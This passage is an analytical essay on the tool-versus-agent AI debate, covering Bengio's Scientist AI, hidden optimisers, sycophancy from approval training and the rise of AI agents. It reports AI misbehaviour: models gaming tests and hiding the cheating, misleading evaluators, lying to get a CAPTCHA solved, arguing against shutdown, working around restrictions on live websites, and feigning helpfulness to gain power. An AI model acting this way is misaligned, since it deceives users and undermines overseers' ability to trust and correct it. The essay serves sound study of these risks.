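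None of this shows that a planner has goals. Yudkowsky said explicitly that the danger came from how hard the plan was to find and did not depend on the planner caring about anything. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker named John likewise attributes the problem to "the actual raw difficulty of the search". It remains unproved that a plan that is hard to find is probably harmful. Chess programs find moves no person would find, and the moves harm nobody. Yudkowsky would reply that a chessboard contains no people, whereas a plan to change the real world has to be carried out among all the things people care about. That is a reason to expect more harmful plans as tasks get harder and less confined, but it does not supply a number for the left-hand column of the table.

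He made an exception for an AI that did science only on observations it had not helped produce. He thought this AI would be more dangerous than one that did mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than one that ran experiments. He did not see how anyone could use this kind of AI to stop other people from building a dangerous one.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has made the strongest recent case for prediction without goals. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $40 million in philanthropic funding, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, called "Scientist AI". One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio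 and his colleagues hoped it would help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and assist research on building still smarter systems safely.

They trace the danger of current systems to training. Language models learn to imitate people, possibly including their urge to survive, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the remedy more formally, beginning with the data. If a web page states that a bridge is safe, the data set records that the page's author wrote this. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and computed results enter as facts.

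The main component, the Predictor, then has to explain why people said what they said. For each claim, its training includes a second statement whose truth nobody has recorded, in this case "the bridge is safe". It learns to give such statements their Bayesian posterior, which is the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from some initial assumptions and updating on the whole data set. When someone asks whether the bridge is safe, the answer should therefore be an estimate of whether it is, not a guess at what a person would write. For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, the Predictor gives each a probability, and users can read the resulting chain.

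Bengio and colleagues also require "consequence-invariant" training, in which developers use a fixed data set and never reward or select a version of the Predictor based on what happened after people saw its answers. Those later events may enter the data for a future version, but only as ordinary observations.

A conventional program controls which answers are released and which actions go ahead. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release or action, and compares the two. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 5% chance of harm if an answer is released and 1% if it is withheld. The odds are 5/95 and 1/99, so release multiplies the odds by about 5.2, which has a natural logarithm of 1.65. If the developers have set the limit on this logarithm at 1, the program withholds the answer.

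The Predictor estimates what would follow from an action proposed by a person or another AI, such as installing a software patch in the example from *AI Safety* (2026). Unlike Karnofsky's GMAGI, it does not rank possible actions. In effect, Bengio and colleagues kept GMAGI's prediction function, the part Tallinn had objected to, and tried to specify how it would work. They moved the choice of action into code that people can inspect. Yudkowsky's objection about the word "effect" still applies, because somebody has to decide which harms to ask about, and a guardrail that checks only for deaths will not report what happens to the music collection.

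Self-fulfilling predictions are a harder test. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that makes it fail, while a reassuring forecast may keep it open, so either forecast could come true. The same problem arises with Viliam_Bur's patient. The 2025 paper suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no influence. In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates the effects of publishing each forecast, and the surrounding program chooses among the consistent ones by written rules. Somebody still has to write a rule that prefers the open bank, but other people can read that rule.

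### The hidden optimiser

Critics of this kind of design worry that a system good enough at prediction might develop aims of its own. For instance, it might seek more computing power or try to make the world easier to predict, since either would improve its predictions. Training might also produce a hidden planner by accident.

Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training never rewards such aims. A Predictor that wanted to cause a disaster would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few of the possible Predictors do that. They express this as a bound:

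probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they group randomly initialised Predictors by how well each meets the training objective and take the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

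The grouping matters because good Predictors are extremely rare among random ones, yet training still finds them. For the argument to work, dangerous Predictors must be rare among equally accurate ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, and that *C* is small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. They have not measured either number. If the skills that make a system good at prediction also make it good at scheming, as Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars suggests, *C* could be large even if no one rewarded scheming. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it never puts into words. Their guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent that people build around the Predictor.

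There is also no system to test yet. The 2026 paper states what the data preparation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Only one of the three papers on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 reports an experiment, and it tested existing open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Because one of the disturbances resembles a technique used in training, the researchers discuss whether models might be able to tell when they are being trained. That possibility is relevant to hidden optimisers in general, but the experiment does not show how a Scientist AI would behave.

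LawZero has raised money faster than it has produced results. In July LawZero (2026) reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail on other companies' AI.

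The best evidence about whether AI systems plan without being designed to comes from ordinary language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and traced its internal activity before it wrote a rhyming second line. Signals for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, and the model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" signal, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a signal for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

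The interventions make this strong evidence that the model had picked a target word and was composing towards it. The experiment shows that planning can arise inside a text generator without anyone programming it in, which makes a hidden optimiser easier to imagine. In GMAGI the search is a visible loop that people can read and limit, whereas here the researchers needed special methods to find even a small plan. But the plan covered one line of verse and served the task the user had set, and the experiment provides no evidence of aims beyond the answer. It also tested a model that writes text, while a Scientist AI would assign probabilities to statements.

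### Reports that please the reader

Evidence on the reporting step is more direct, because companies have trained language models on people's approval for years. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users who tried it seemed to like it. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

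*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025) isolates the effect better, with a controlled comparison of models before and after training on human approval. The study gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, then checked their judgements against the right answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18.3 on programming problems. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run. If reviewers of plans got worse by about as much as people did on the long passages, and caught 66% of harmful plans instead of 90%, the harmful share in the top row of the table would rise from 1.1% to 3.6%.

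People also seem to reward the flattery. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Developers who train on such ratings will push their models towards flattery, even unintentionally.

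These results support Yudkowsky's warning about reports chosen for their effect on the reader. The program he described would model the reader each time it chose its words, whereas these models can acquire misleading ways of writing during training, so the finished model need not work out how to mislead anyone. The results count against using a chatbot trained on approval to report plans, which is tempting whenever a plan is too complicated to show on a map and has to be explained in words. They do not count against the tool Karnofsky described in 2012, because its report was meant to be a fixed procedure, like the display of a map, which is not trained on approval.

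## Whether AI would be built as a tool

Human review can make AI safer only if people build systems that wait for it. Karnofsky expected developers to do this without any rule or campaign, because he thought they already built almost all software that way. He wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky overestimated how readily other people would arrive at that design. This part of the dispute concerns what engineers and their customers would choose to do, and by late 2026 they had already made many of those choices.

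### The forecast of 2011

Karnofsky and Tallinn had discussed the grounds for the forecast by email a year earlier. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software makes predictions and suggestions for people and gives them ways to examine the results. He wrote that people connect a program to something that acts only once they are very confident that this is safe. Letting Google Maps drive the car, he wrote, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He expected teams close to AGI to be just as careful. They might ask the unfinished system how to improve it and consider its answers, but they would be unlikely to give it open-ended authority to act in the world.

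Karnofsky also thought people would have to work out how humans get from data to predictions before they could build AGI. A program can learn chess by trial and error because people know all the rules and can simulate the game. To learn general intelligence that way, he argued, a program would seem to need a perfect simulation of the entire real world, which looked infeasible. People would instead have to write down the human method for a faster machine, so they would understand the resulting predictor. He doubted that even a very intelligent program could easily improve on that method, because evolution had spent millions of years on it.

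On 24 June 2011 Tallinn restated the forecast as three conditions. Barring other disasters, the first AGI would be a GMAGI, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. He understood Karnofsky to put the chance of all three at 99% or more. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. If the conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7% for all three to have a 99% chance of holding. If each has a probability of 90%, the chance of all three is 73%. Tallinn put that chance below 10% because the forecast had "too many ANDs", and probably below 1% after weighing other evidence.

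### A loop around the predictor

Tallinn thought a tool would be unstable whatever its makers intended. Somebody need only write a short "master program" that repeatedly asks the predictor for the best action and performs it. In his example, the master program tries to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. In plain form it runs:

```
repeat:
    packet = the internet message predicted to leave the least oxygen
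    send(packet)
```

Together, the predictor and the loop make an agent, even though the predictor still only answers questions and the loop contains no intelligence. Karnofsky agreed that adding the loop would probably be trivial. He was less sure how much a program that could only send messages could accomplish compared with a well-funded, able-bodied person.

Tallinn also expected groups with rival GMAGIs to face "enormous strategic pressure" to improve their predictions, sabotage each other, and cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted this but thought it hardly relevant, because the first reckless person to switch on a GMAGI would probably take over the world before any rival mattered. His answer assumes that one group gets well ahead. If several companies stay close together, as they have so far, the time lost waiting for people matters a great deal.

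In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky disputed the premise about existing software. Computers reallocate memory, and cars change the fuel mix or apply stability control, without asking permission. Factory robots move without suggesting the motion to a worker, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the software that shows them things and overlook the rest, and that developers include a human when the advice is worth the trouble, which more often than not it isn't.

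These examples refute the claim that nearly all software is a tool. They are weaker evidence against the claim that people wait until they are confident before letting software act, because a stability control system does one thing to one car and engineers can test it. Nobody in 2012 had software that could act across many fields, so there was no direct evidence of how people would treat it.

### Why agents would win

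In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern developed the cost argument and added a second argument, about intelligence. Gwern expects users to prefer agents because agents are worth more, and expects agents to become more capable because they can choose what to learn from. Despite the title, neither argument requires tools to have desires.

The economic argument starts with the time people take to review a program's plans. Suppose a program needs 30 minutes to prepare a plan and a person needs another 30 to review it. Making the program 100 times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 30.3, which is less than twice as fast. Removing the reviewer as well cuts it to 18 seconds. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the reviewer, even if some of the unreviewed plans are worse.

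In a commercial example, YouTube's engineers replaced a model that predicted which video a person would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. The new model accounted for how each recommendation affects what the viewer does later. The work's lead author called the change the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

Reviewers can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players won by choosing among moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern concludes that a person in the loop may eventually introduce more errors than they correct.

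Chess is a favourable case for this argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. The driver who rejected the toll bridge was no better than the program at finding routes, but she had information about her own wishes that the program lacked. A better planning program would make her planning skill unnecessary, but better planning would not supply that information.

A hypothetical experiment illustrates Gwern's second argument. Suppose a material cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a program has to find the threshold to within one degree. If it gets test results at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them. If it can order its own tests, it starts at 500, then tests 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finishes in ten tests. In general, choosing the examples can reduce the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly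 log(1/ε).

Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, and which examples to train on, and a learning program can design other networks. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional strength by predicting the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

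But Karnofsky's tool could do much of this. A program that decides which part of a map to study has not acted on anything outside itself, and it can still stop and display its answer. AlphaGo played itself in a simulation with known rules, and Karnofsky had said trial and error would work in that case. Gwern's argument is much stronger for experiments in the real world, because no fixed data set contains the result of a test that nobody has run. Karnofsky wanted people to review requests for such experiments at first, which brings back the delay of waiting for a person.

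Gwern even doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Drivers follow its directions and so change the traffic, their phones report the new traffic to Google, and Google is presumably always testing changes that might increase use. Gwern calls the result a "secret agent". That description fits Google and its software together better than it fits the route-finder alone, which still only ranks routes. But the example does show that a program can change a city's traffic without controlling any cars, if enough drivers follow its directions.

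### Prediction and services

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents would specialise. He argued that training a model to make predictions on static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. By his account, 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, one of OpenAI's language models, went into a network that predicts the next piece of text. He called this network an "intelligence forklift", which a light adapter turns into a useful chatbot. He did not deny that people would build agents, or insist on keeping a human in every loop.

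This is a good reply to the argument about intelligence, because a very general system had learned nearly everything from data it did not choose. It does not address the economic argument. If a light adapter can turn a predictor into a chatbot, another might turn it into an agent, much as Tallinn's loop would.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the picture of AI as a single mind. He wrote that studies of superintelligence usually start from a rational agent with a utility function, which began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed starting instead from how people produce AI systems, through research and development. In his model, general ability comes from a large collection of services, and no single agent has to be in charge of them. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or developing new services.

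Bostrom had already given a reason for doubt in *Superintelligence*. He thought a modern economy contained too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that many would change before the software was finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would therefore have a great advantage. Later developments support Bostrom on this point, because a single language model now translates, writes programs and answers questions on almost any subject. But people still often use one in the way Drexler's account describes, giving it a bounded job and then checking the result.

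### From language models to agents

The early large language models looked more like Karnofsky's forecast than anything SI had described. They were general, had learned from a fixed body of text, and answered questions without an explicit goal in the world. When Ben West asked in April 2023 how the predictions had turned out, JP Addison answered in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* that both sides had been fairly wrong. He said single systems were useful for many more things than the tool camp would have predicted, but were also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him. He was tempted to call it a tie. On rereading Karnofsky, though, he thought the narrower claim, that AI need not be an agent, had held up.

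Another commenter, Habryka, disputed the description, arguing that the models predict humans, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk people out of shutting it down. On LessWrong, someone answering the same question credited Karnofsky with "sort of foreseeing the generative AI boom" but thought Gwern was winning in the end, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

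A commenter in the LessWrong discussion also made a point in favour of Karnofsky's code sketch. MIRI had used the story of a broom that is enchanted to fill a cauldron and floods the room, because its goal leaves out everything else its owner cares about. The commenter noted that ChatGPT usually avoids such literal readings and interprets requests with a good deal of common sense. By then, the part of GMAGI closest to working was the one that works out what the user wants, which Yudkowsky had called magical in 2012.

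Daniel Kokotajlo made the clearest new forecast, writing that the world was not heading towards AI tools by default and that "coordination is needed to not build agents". He would count himself very wrong if, five years later, in 2028, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without a human or to learn as they went, and no coordinated slowdown explained it. His forecast was borne out before then, as developers trained language models by reinforcement on tasks such as programming and connected them to web browsers and other software that let them act.

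Yudkowsky and Soares described this change in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They pointed out that companies were building agents because users wanted them and investors were excited. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents". METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, had found that this length was growing exponentially.

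They also made a stronger claim, that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them. Developers grow AI through training rather than design its behaviour piece by piece, and training for effectiveness tends to produce something more driven. Their evidence includes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem. Some users reported that it then hid the cheating in other files. They also cite GPT-4, which got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out machines, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

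These cases show that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence that a predictor becomes an agent by itself, because people had given these systems tasks. Addison had read the tests of GPT-4 as evidence against this, since the evaluators seemed to have to coax it into showing even rudimentary agency.

People still supervise much of the work. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). This appears to support Karnofsky's picture of people and software working together, although steering a code change is looser supervision than approving a plan before the software acts. An agent can edit files and run programs many times before a person looks at the result.

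The same month, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A system that only displayed its plans could not have taken these actions. Karnofsky had expected people to connect AI to the world only when they were very confident in it, but a developer known for its concern with safety had connected Claude too early. However, Anthropic discovered the problem through use and pulled back, which is the kind of feedback he had hoped for.

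Karnofsky's account of how AGI would originate has held up less well than his forecast of how it would be used. Developers trained networks whose workings they do not fully understand, rather than writing down the human method of prediction. They trained these networks first on fixed data and then increasingly by trial and error, without needing a perfect simulation of the world. Tallinn was right that people would add the loop. As one commenter observed in 2023, people on the internet had already shown that they would quickly give a model the means to act if a laboratory did not.

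### Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky gave up much of the forecast years before these agents existed. By 2016 he was leading Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that had begun to fund work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016) he recalled having thought that experts might be unconcerned about AI risk because of the distinction between tools and agents. He then got to know the field and found no such unstated argument. When Bostrom's book came out, Karnofsky saw no AI researchers respond with anything like the distinction, which made him doubt that it mattered at all.

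Karnofsky gives his technical reasons in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had come to think that reinforcement learning might make agents quicker and easier to build than tools. Reinforcement learning and deep learning together also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers, though he had guessed that this would generally be possible. In 2012 he had known that either of these might turn out to be true, but had thought both unlikely. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

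Karnofsky lost confidence in tools just before the period that best fit his earlier forecast, when the most general systems were predictors trained on fixed text. His worry about transparency still applied to these systems, and his point about reinforcement learning has seemed stronger since developers began to train agents with it.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, where he works on designing its Responsible Scaling Policy and on other preparations for highly advanced AI, according to Clearer Thinking. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that July, he described AI as potentially the second advanced species ever. He thought the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing suspicious and be as helpful as possible. People would then keep putting it in charge of more, he thought, whereas in 2011 he had thought no reasonable person would be tempted to hand over control of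 the car.

### Tools as a policy

Some people who now argue for tool AI treat it as a choice that society has to make and enforce. The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which he founded with Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others. In *Keep the Future Human*, which he revised in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) calls for people to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI. He writes that nearly everybody says they want more powerful and trustworthy tools, but that "it is not the trajectory we are actually on".

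Aguirre defines AGI as AI with high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Karnofsky called his GMAGI an AGI, but it would not meet this definition because it would be highly general and intelligent but have little autonomy. Both men think people should keep the decision to act, but Aguirre does not expect market forces to produce that outcome. In the podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 11 May 2026, he argued for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, backed by legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

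These measures address the pressures that Tallinn and Gwern described. If a company has to pay for the damage its agent does, it gains less by removing the reviewer. Limits on access could make it harder for a stranger to turn a powerful model into an agent by running it in a loop, though they would be difficult to enforce once anyone could download such a model. International cooperation matters because a country that insists on review may otherwise lose business or a war to one that doesn't.

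Karnofsky's recent views suggest that such cooperation would be hard. He told Wiblin that many developers do not believe in the risks or want to slow down, so he rejects the common view that all companies would prefer to go slower if the others did. If he is right, a voluntary agreement to build tools would leave out the developers most likely to build agents. He did not expect companies to solve this alone, and saw no way to make the risk low without government policy.
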